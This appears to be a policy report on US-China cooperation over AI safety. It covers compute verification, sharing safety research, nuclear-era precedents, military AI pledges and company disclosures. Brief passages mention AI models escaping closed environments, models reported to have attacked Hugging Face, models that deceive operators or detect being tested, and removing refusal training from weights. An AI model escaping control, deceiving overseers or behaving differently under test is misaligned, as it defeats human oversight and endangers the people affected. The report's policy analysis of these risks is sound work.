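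The closest counterpart to the 1988 experiment would test a way of measuring compute. The host could run a job on 10,000 chips for a day, using about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, and seal the exact figure in an envelope. The visitors would estimate the figure from power meters before opening the envelope. The two sides would then swap roles. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved technical problems. If the visitors were wrong by a factor of two, both governments would learn this before either used the method to accuse the other. Neither would have to reveal a frontier model. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification one of the safer subjects for rivals to share.

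### Tests and contacts between the United States and China

Bucknall and colleagues describe official US-China contacts up to early 2025, none of which was a visit to a data centre or a hosted test. The joint testing exercise they cite was between the AI safety institutes of two allies, the United States and Britain. Outside evaluators have since begun working inside some American companies, but not for a rival government. The September 2026 announcements do not provide for visits. Bessent's plan to compare how the two countries test models before release could lead to a hosted test, since experts who compare methods may want to try them on the same model.

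Governments can already test some foreign models without an invitation. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, and judged them less secure than American ones. Chinese researchers can't examine the leading American models in the same way, because the companies keep the weights private. Hosted tests would therefore be most useful for those models and for unreleased models in either country.

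## Sharing safety technology and research with a rival

If a state's experts test a rival's AI model and find that it tends to break out of closed environments, the state has to decide whether to help the rival fix it. It may want to help because a rival's accidents can harm it too. A nuclear weapon that goes off by mistake could start a war, and an escaped model can enter any country's networks. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the GCSP opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

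Knowledge that makes a technology safer can also make it work better or show a rival how the sharing state's version works. Nuclear scientists faced this problem decades before AI researchers did.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, where an officer or an ally might otherwise have used a weapon without permission. American officials had reason to want Soviet weapons locked too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would be as deadly as an authorised one.

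Accounts differ on how much the United States told Moscow about its coded locks for nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, write that it shared basic designs in the early 1960s, when the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The easiest disclosure to document is a smaller one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, spoke publicly about the locks at an arms control conference in Michigan. Soviet weapons later had coded locks too, but this doesn't prove that the United States shared designs, because Soviet engineers could have worked from the idea alone.

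The idea of putting locks on weapons was safe to share because it doesn't help anyone build a more powerful bomb. It could still have a military use, since a government that trusts its locks may be more willing to keep weapons near the front line.

China later asked for the same technology. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen in the early 1980s and brought the request back to Washington. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), American officials refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agnew thought the refusal was short-sighted. The treaty's ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China had already tested its first bomb in 1964. However, American secrecy law might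 also have been an obstacle. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with locks.

### American and Russian weapons laboratories

The largest programme of this kind began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Russia inherited tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and a workforce it could barely pay, and Western governments feared that thieves would take bomb material or that scientists would sell their skills. In 1992 the heads of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites for the first time. Some of them had got to know each other in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly measured nuclear tests.

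American and Russian teams started with basic science. They produced some of the strongest magnetic fields ever made, studied plutonium and improved computer models. Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart in Sarov, a city that Soviet maps had left out, produced more than 400 papers together, according to *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016).

In January 1993 the laboratory directors signed an agreement that extended the work to the security of Russian nuclear material. Joint teams looked for ways a thief could get in, designed equipment and strengthened protection at sites across the country. After early successes at Sarov and at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the Russian navy and missile forces let Americans work at sites that stored warheads. The navy admitted only a few people at first and made them promise not to tell even their colleagues what they were doing.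 In signalling theory, giving the Americans this access was a costly signal, because they learned how Russia guarded its weapons.

In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of that history, Hecker (2016) reports that nobody stole or sold a Russian nuclear weapon, that Russia lost very little material and that few secrets leaked with emigrating scientists. Hecker is not a neutral judge, because he directed Los Alamos at the time and helped found the programme. Russian guards might also have prevented some of these disasters without help. The case for the security work is still strong, because the work closed gaps that the two sides had found together.

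The programme had been shrinking for about a decade when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Washington then withheld cooperation on science and nuclear energy but offered to continue the security work. Moscow wanted the scientific cooperation but no longer wanted Americans working on security at its sites. In Hecker's account, each government considered the work that the other wanted to be a favour. Russia ended the work on securing nuclear material in December 2014 and cancelled a research agreement in 2016.

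Officials in Moscow said that the United States had exploited Russia's weakness in the 1990s. Hecker (2016) replied that the Russian laboratories had lost no secrets and had emerged from the decade able to recover. The quarrel also disrupted plans for a history of the programme, which Hecker had intended to publish with two Russian laboratory directors. In 2015 they told him that politics no longer allowed a joint book.

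### The US-China exchange

A similar exchange with China was smaller and ended sooner. American and Chinese physicists had visited each other's laboratories since the 1970s, and in July 1994 the State Department approved a formal programme. Hecker and four colleagues went to China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang that October. He learned only later that the laboratory had carried out a nuclear test that week.

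The State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine technologies for guarding, controlling and accounting for nuclear material in one system.

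Then a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, investigated China's acquisition of American technology. Its report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen designs of the most advanced American warheads. Newspapers focused on Los Alamos, and prosecutors had Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there, held in solitary confinement. They never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

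An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also noted that contacts between laboratories could be valuable. The joint projects could not have caused the original leak, because the CIA received the document revealing it in 1995, two years before the projects began.

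China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and no letter ever met the general's condition. Work with China's civilian institutes resumed, and before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved security at eight sites with radioactive material. Meanwhile, Russia's weapons laboratories continued to work with China's.

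Hecker regrets that the United States lost one of its few views into the Chinese programme, but his account gives his critics some support. He thinks Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories organised research more than they wanted particular secrets, and that the Chinese laboratories later rebuilt themselves along American lines. Security officers can't easily stop a visitor from learning how a good laboratory works, even if they check every document for classified material. The Americans were collecting information too. Of the five who visited China's test site in 1990, three worked in or with intelligence analysis.

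### Four risks in four areas of AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks of cooperating with a rival on technical AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then considered how far each risk applied to four areas of research.

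| Area | More capable AI everywhere | More help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely when a method only confirms a claim | Unlikely when both sides already know the facts | Possible, especially about chips and site security | A hidden flaw could help a cheat pass |
| Protocols, or agreed procedures | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Very unlikely | Avoidable, if the text is not too detailed | Little, but states may bend standards in their favour |
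| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since computers and software have many uses | Possible, though partners may notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse and tampering are both possible |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, but a test can become a target | Possible, through methods that get the best out of a model | Likely for hacking and weapons tests | Greater if partners get access to models |

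They judged verification research and protocols to be easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not advise states to avoid the last two. They based this ranking on argument rather than measurement, and did not weigh the benefits of each area.

If American and Chinese engineers together wrote a program that records how much compute a training run uses, neither side would learn from it how to build a better model, because the program only counts arithmetic operations. One team could hide a flaw that makes the program undercount on command, but both governments could publish the code and pay outsiders to look for flaws, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. Jointly designing a monitoring device attached to a chip would be harder, because the designers would need to know the chip in detail. The favourable rating therefore suits software better than hardware.

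The obvious candidate for a shared protocol is a common definition of an AI incident, which the channel set up by the September 2026 agreement still needs. GCSP offers a list that includes theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and serious loss of control, with a report due within about 72 hours. Negotiators could discuss such a list without revealing secrets, but they would still argue over it. For instance, if the definition covered only the very largest models, the country with most of them would do most of the reporting. And 72 hours would be much too long if a model was out of control in a power grid. These are ordinary bargaining problems, so the low risk rating seems right.

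Infrastructure is too broad a category for a single risk rating, because sharing a computing centre for safety research is much riskier than sharing software. At 40% efficiency, 10,000 chips of the H100 class could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days, enough to train a model that a company would have to report to the European Commission. Chinese researchers might also gain the use of chips that American export rules keep from them. Bucknall and colleagues reply that partners on a shared system could more easily notice a rival's progress, but this works only if somebody checks what the machines are running. Software is already being shared, as Britain's AI institute lets anyone use Inspect, its program for testing models.

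Sharing evaluations calls for caution when they test dangerous capabilities. A test of whether a model can help someone make a deadly virus shows which steps its designers consider difficult, and gives a malicious developer a score to improve. The way testers prompt the model can also be sensitive, because it may reveal how to make models more capable. Researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into products. But a test of whether a model makes false statements in English and Chinese would expose little, and experts from both countries could write a better one together.

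The common definition of an incident is probably the safest of the four projects, but it would also do the least to stop a model from escaping.

### The dispute over alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI models do what their developers intend. It is the hardest case for a government deciding what to share, because the same methods can both prevent accidents and make a product more useful.

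A country can't protect itself from a rival's runaway model by aligning only its own models, which gives it a reason to share safety technology and research with that rival. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which sets out the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Sharing can also correct errors, since a method that works on one company's models may fail on another's.

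Opponents of sharing can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones people preferred. Researchers developed the method partly to make models follow human wishes, but it also helped turn programs that continued text into assistants that people would pay for. A government that had shared it early with a rival would have given away a commercial advantage.

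The Singapore document itself contains evidence for this side. It describes doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to wider use of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, and describes progress on these problems as a help to innovation. If so, safety research has competitive value, and a rival that receives it may be able to use AI more widely, including in its armed forces. An aligned military system also obeys its own government more reliably, which does not reassure the government it is aimed at.

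Sharing a safety method can increase the total risk if it leads a rival to run more systems. Suppose a rival runs 100 powerful systems, each with a 0.02% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, for a total chance of about 2%. A shared method that halves the risk from each system would lower the total to about 1%. But if the rival then trusts its systems enough to run 300 of them, the total rises to about 3%. Locks on nuclear weapons could have the same effect if they encouraged a government to spread its weapons more widely.

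Supporters can answer that companies and armies are likely to expand their use of AI with or without better alignment. If the rival was going to run 300 systems anyway, sharing the method would cut its accident risk from 6% to 3%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much safety concerns limit the rival's use of AI. Where competition is intense, they may not limit it much, which strengthens the case for sharing.

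Governments could also treat different kinds of alignment work differently. A method for catching a model that deceives its operators adds less to the model's abilities than a better training method does. Bucknall and colleagues similarly think that rivals could evaluate monitoring and control systems together without the risks of evaluating the models themselves. A training method that gives a company a large commercial lead is much harder to share, and the company may refuse to share it even if its government wants to.

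### What researchers already share

Much safety research reaches rivals without any agreement, because universities and companies publish it. States also benefit from research published in rival countries. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published residual networks, a neural network design that developers around the world adopted. A government that wanted to keep alignment research from a rival would first have to stop its own scientists from publishing, which would slow their work too.

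American and Chinese scientists write papers together more often than scientists from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and still held that place in 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

Other contacts are meant to produce agreement more than new research. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Western and Chinese scientists, who issue joint statements about the dangers of AI and how to reduce them. At their 2024 meeting in Venice, they singled out verification as a topic for joint research. These are Track II talks, so the statements do not bind any government.

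The Singapore document came out of a larger meeting in May 2026. Its contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance on the Chinese side. Staff of a Chinese state research academy and of British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes also contributed, but nobody from the US government did. Everyone took part as an individual. They agreed, among other things, on the need for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. The document is a shared list of problems, and a company that signed up to it may still keep its solutions to itself.

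Governments were more directly involved in the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain led the work, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024. A common summary can save diplomats from arguing about basic facts, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may pressure its writers to make it suit national interests.

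Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that such contacts can help rivals understand each other and sometimes change minds on a narrow question. Hecker cites a review by Brad Roberts, an American nuclear policy expert, of US-China talks that officials joined unofficially alongside outside experts. Roberts found that the talks had improved each side's understanding of the other's terms and fears, but had neither led to lasting changes in policy nor greatly reduced mistrust. Chinese specialists told Hecker in 2004 that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and it took several visits and workshops to persuade them to prepare for it before the Olympics.

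Unofficial talks can also outlast official ones. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, held a dialogue on nuclear security with Chinese partners in July 2026, although rivalry had derailed the official work (NTI 2026). They met at a training centre outside Beijing that the American and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier.

The next step for AI could be for the US and China to compare testing methods, as Bessent expects them to do in their official dialogue. The risk depends on what they exchange. Neither side has much to lose by discussing protocols, such as who tests a model, at what stage and what happens when it fails. But handing over the questions they use to test hacking skills would risk exposing secrets, as in a hosted evaluation.

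The former American officials quoted by Chow value AI talks partly as a way to study China, so Beijing may send diplomats with prepared answers instead of engineers. In the US-Russian programme, by contrast, the scientists who knew the problems dealt with each other directly. Most scientists with comparable knowledge of AI work for companies, which would have to agree to send them.

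## Declared restraint and talks on military AI

Joint research requires a willing partner, but a government can pledge on its own not to do something, such as test a certain weapon or let a computer decide to launch one. Few such pledges provide for inspections, yet some have led rivals to remove thousands of weapons. Others have changed very little. Since 2023, governments have made several pledges about military AI.

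### How a pledge can work without verification

A promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of a state's intentions, but critics can still cite it as a standard for the state's conduct. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that states can lie about their plans more easily when there are no agreed rules that others can use to shame them.

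A pledge also gives a government's own officials a rule they can be held to. After President Nixon gave up biological and toxin weapons in 1969 and 1970, CIA staff kept about 11 grams of deadly shellfish toxin. When a Senate committee investigated in 1975, the agency's director had to explain why his staff had disobeyed a presidential order.

Finally, a state can make a pledge to encourage a rival to match it. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that one side in the Cold War should announce small steps in advance, carry them out on schedule and ask the other side to respond in kind. Each step had to be small enough not to endanger the country that took it. A leader can take such a step within weeks, and Shoker and colleagues note that an American president doesn't need Congress to approve a non-binding measure. But a government can also withdraw such a measure quickly,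 for instance in protest at a rival's actions.

### Biological weapons and short-range nuclear weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. This sacrificed little military strength, because germ weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The army destroyed its stocks in the early 1970s, and part of its main biological laboratory became a cancer research centre.

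Nixon's decision helped negotiators complete the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. But the Soviet Union did not follow his example, and it expanded its own biological weapons work after signing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet scientists had not believed Nixon's announcement. Although they could read that American laboratories had closed, they could not rule out secret ones.

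The 1991 pledges worked better. On 27 September, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a similar list, and President Yeltsin confirmed and extended it in January 1992. By comparison, the two countries had taken nine years to negotiate a treaty on long-range weapons.

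Both governments had reasons to act anyway. Many of the American weapons in West Germany could have reached only East Germany, Poland or Czechoslovakia, which were no longer enemies. Soviet warheads were spread across republics that might soon become independent, and Moscow had moved the short-range ones to Russia by May 1992. Outsiders could see some of the changes, such as the disbanding of missile units, but nobody counted the warheads. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully kept its promises. Russia denied this.

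### Test moratoria on Earth and in space

Gorbachev had tried a similar approach six years earlier with less success. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused. His officials called the offer propaganda because the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, and they said the United States needed to keep testing to modernise its weapons. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the pause, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

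Seismometers could have detected any sizeable Soviet test, so the problem was that the United States was unwilling to join the pause. The pause was still useful in one way, because it led the Soviet Academy of Sciences to let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic stations near the test site in Kazakhstan in 1986, two years before the two governments made joint measurements there. Gorbachev announced another pause in October 1991. This time the US Congress responded with its own in 1992, and the United States and Russia signed a complete test ban in 1996.

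The most recent major example is a pledge not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. US vice-president Kamala Harris made it on behalf of the United States in April 2022, five months after Russia blew up one of its old satellites. By the end of 2023, 36 other states had made the same commitment, including every member of the European Union. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against it and India abstaining.

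Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and of these only the United States has pledged not to carry out such tests. The other 36 states that made the pledge had never done so. The American pledge also required little of it, because the navy had already hit a satellite in 2008 and the country could still keep the missile, test it without hitting anything, or use it in a war. Russia and China say they want a treaty against weapons in space instead. A breach of the pledge would be very easy to detect, however, since radars in many countries would track the debris.

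| Pledge | Military cost | How outsiders could see a breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Poorly, because laboratories look alike | Moscow signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | Partly, from changes to units and bases | Moscow matched it in eight days |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Moderate | Well, with seismometers | Washington refused |
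| US anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Very well, from debris | 36 states followed, but not Russia, China or India |

The withdrawals of 1991 were the clearest success. They required little sacrifice, others could see at least part of what happened, and the rival was ready to respond. A pledge that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of intentions, but that mattered less in 1991 because both governments mainly wanted dangerous weapons in safer places.

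### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call for the responsible use of military AI. At the summit, the US government also published its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

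States that endorse the declaration agree to review new AI weapons for compliance with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their working lives, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that passage from the final version in November 2023.

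By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies and partners, but China, Russia and India had not. China had proposed its own Global AI Initiative in October 2023, which Shoker and colleagues describe as a response to the American declaration.

A rival would find it hard to tell whether an endorsing state was keeping its word, because training courses and legal reviews happen inside defence ministries and a military can test a system badly for years before anyone notices. Shoker and colleagues suggest that endorsing states exchange their test results, including those from attempts to make models misbehave. They think a state could do this with less risk of revealing how it built a system. If the state later blamed an accident on a flaw it had already disclosed, other states would have more reason to believe it. But an exchange among endorsing states would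 mostly inform countries that already trust one another.

Support for the REAIM texts has since fallen. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. These two countries, which have the most powerful AI, have instead made their recent statements on the subject to each other.

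### American and Chinese statements on human control

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, both governments published a statement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress wrote a similar principle into the American defence law it passed the next month.

The 2024 statement is narrower than the passage Washington dropped a year earlier, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and recommended an immediate response, and a president with six minutes to decide accepted the recommendation, the government would still have kept its promise because a human made the decision.

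The two leaders' meetings in 2026 produced less closely matched accounts.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | Talks on risks and benefits, joint prevention of misuse, and AI "must be kept under human control"; the incident channel appears in a separate list of results |
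| Shenzhen, November 2026 | According to Bessent, humans must be involved in major military action | AI should always remain under human control |

The American account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from a television interview that treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human.

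Xinhua's English account of the meeting includes Xi's remark about human control but doesn't mention military use. The fuller Chinese account by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), reports that Trump named super intelligence as a field for cooperation, but it doesn't mention military use either. Press offices often leave out things that leaders have agreed on, so the omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. But it weakens the understanding as a public standard, because a critic couldn't use China's own words to hold China to it.

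Bessent's versions also differ in scope, since one covers "any" military decision and the other only major actions. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human would be too slow. Both navies have such guns, so they would already be breaking a rule about "any" military decision. A rule about major actions is more realistic, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as major. A cyberattack on a power grid might count, even though it involves no troop movements.

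They would also need to decide what counts as human involvement. If a system proposed 300 targets an hour and one officer had to approve them all, the officer would have 12 seconds for each. Shoker and colleagues note that states have no agreed definition of autonomy and suggest making it an early subject of confidence-building talks. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

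The understanding would have two of the features that helped in 1991. Governments would give up little by keeping a human in charge of major attacks, since few leaders would want to hand that power to a machine, and both governments have an interest in avoiding an accidental war. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of miscalculation and escalation from military AI. But a breach would be almost impossible to detect. After a missile strike, radar data could show where the missile came from but not whether an officer had approved the launch, and the attacker could easily produce an officer who said he had.

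The two governments could make the promise somewhat easier to judge by explaining their procedures to each other. For example, each could describe which officer approves a strike, what information they see and how long they normally have to decide. If one side later deployed a system too fast for the procedure it had described, the other could ask why.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks. They set no date for the talks, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five recognised nuclear powers had made a similar declaration in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Such a declaration fails the test of visible breach in a different way,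 because only a nuclear war would clearly breach it.

### Pledges about powerful AI

The pledges so far cover particular weapons and decisions. Patell and Guest propose a broader pledge by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. They think no single measure would make this pledge credible, but several together might.

The package begins with diplomacy. American officials would repeat the promise in public and in private, and point to benefits that other countries would share, such as new medicines. Regular talks would also help them find out whether rival governments believed the promise or were considering an attack.

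As a next step, developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave, and train their models to refuse to help violate it. Government rules would limit access to any version without this training and require audits of its use and publication of any changes to the specification. Patell and Guest add that presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could promise to use secret AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression.

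| Measure | Possible breach | Whether a rival could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise to respect sovereignty | An attack or covert interference | Often, but only once it had begun |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | A developer deletes the passage, or trains a copy to ignore it | The deletion, if the document is public, but not the copy |
| Rules for government use | An agency secretly uses an unrestricted model | Only through an audit or a leak |
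| Officials with a record of restraint | A president replaces them | Yes, but there may be innocent reasons |
| Secret AI weapons for defence only | The military uses one first | Probably, but too late |
| Congressional approval for a first strike | A president acts without asking | Yes if the strike is open, perhaps not if it is covert |

Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A military agency could therefore use an altered copy while the published model specification stayed the same.

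The rule about Congress would need careful wording. Patell and Guest examine a 2014 bill that defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An attack that machines carried out in an afternoon might not meet that definition. Covert action is even harder to monitor, because in extraordinary circumstances a president may tell only eight leading members of Congress about it.

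Combining measures helps less if one decision can defeat them all. Suppose a state breaches three measures, and a rival has a 30% chance of detecting each breach. If the chances were independent, the rival would detect at least one breach about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>). But if the same secrecy order hid all three, the chance of detecting any of them could stay close to 30%.

Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons built so that they can fire only at an attacker. These would make a breach impossible rather than visible, but a rival would have to inspect the weapons to believe it. Another speculative idea is a mechanism that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first.

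As of December 2026, no state appears to have adopted the package. In older documents such as the UN Charter, the United States has promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, but it has not applied that promise specifically to AI. Trump's opposition to global AI rules need not prevent such a pledge, since a promise about how the government uses AI would not impose new rules on companies.

In September 2026, American and Chinese experts proposed keeping AI systems out of nuclear networks. A narrower promise by the two governments, not to send AI systems into each other's nuclear command networks, might be easier to monitor. The targeted government would have a chance of finding an intruding system, although it might struggle to prove who had sent it. But the governments would give up more by making this promise than the one on human control, because intelligence agencies may want access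 to those networks.

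## Company disclosures as a source of reassurance between governments

Most of what outsiders can read about the leading AI models comes from companies, not governments. American developers publish a system card for each major model, and safety frameworks that set out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Any foreign ministry can download these documents, but companies write them for customers, regulators and the public, so a rival government has to work out for itself what they imply about the company's home state.

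### From a company's test to an official's belief

A company's disclosure can reassure a foreign government through a series of steps, each of which can go wrong. Suppose an American company tests whether its new model can break into a power grid's control system, finds that the model usually fails, and reports this in the system card. An analyst in Beijing summarizes the card, and an official who feared an attack on China's grid reads the summary and worries a little less.

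Tests may miss some of a model's abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model in June 2026. METR could not determine an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Tests may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

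The company then decides what to publish. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but a foreign analyst who relied on it would have been more confident than Anthropic's own staff that the pace had not doubled.

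Foreign analysts also have to find a company's report and see why it matters. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed technical report on its V3 model, yet American officials were caught off guard when its next model, R1, came out a month later. OpenAI had told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). Governments learn about foreign models partly from domestic companies, which can misjudge their rivals.

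Finally, the official has to believe the report. Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do, and recommend joint testing to back up system cards.

### What American and Chinese developers publish

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks from the United States and elsewhere. Under all nine, developers should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The nine differ more on which models they cover and who sees the results.

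| Place | What the law requires | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents | The framework and model reports, with some redactions |
| European Union | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft | Some summaries, mainly from companies that signed a voluntary code |
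| China | Companies must test and register many AI services before offering them to the public | A list of registered services, without full test results |

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and earn over $500 million a year. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but foreign governments don't see the summaries.

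Much of the detail in American system cards, including most individual test results, is still voluntary, and its quality varies. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. California lets developers decide whether to hire an outside evaluator, while a bill that Illinois approved in 2026 requires it. Several companies also let the US government test models before release, under voluntary agreements. These tests inform Washington, but Beijing may see them mainly as evidence that the companies work closely with the government.

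Chinese law focuses on services for the public. Companies test whether a model produces banned political content, among other things, and file the results with the internet regulator. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, judged that these rules probably slow public products but not frontier research. Newer guidance from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has a separate tier for systems near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to GCSP.

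In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed voluntary safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about risks. The text set no danger level at which a company would have to stop. The commitments that 20 companies from several countries signed around the 2024 Seoul AI summit did ask each company to define such a level. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed those as well.

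The most detailed Chinese document is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025, by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, and uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that nobody should accept. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line, though most had reached the yellow zone for persuasion. A Western ministry can learn from this that prominent Chinese researchers worry about much the same dangers as Western researchers do. The framework doesn't bind other Chinese companies, so it is weaker evidence of how those companies behave.

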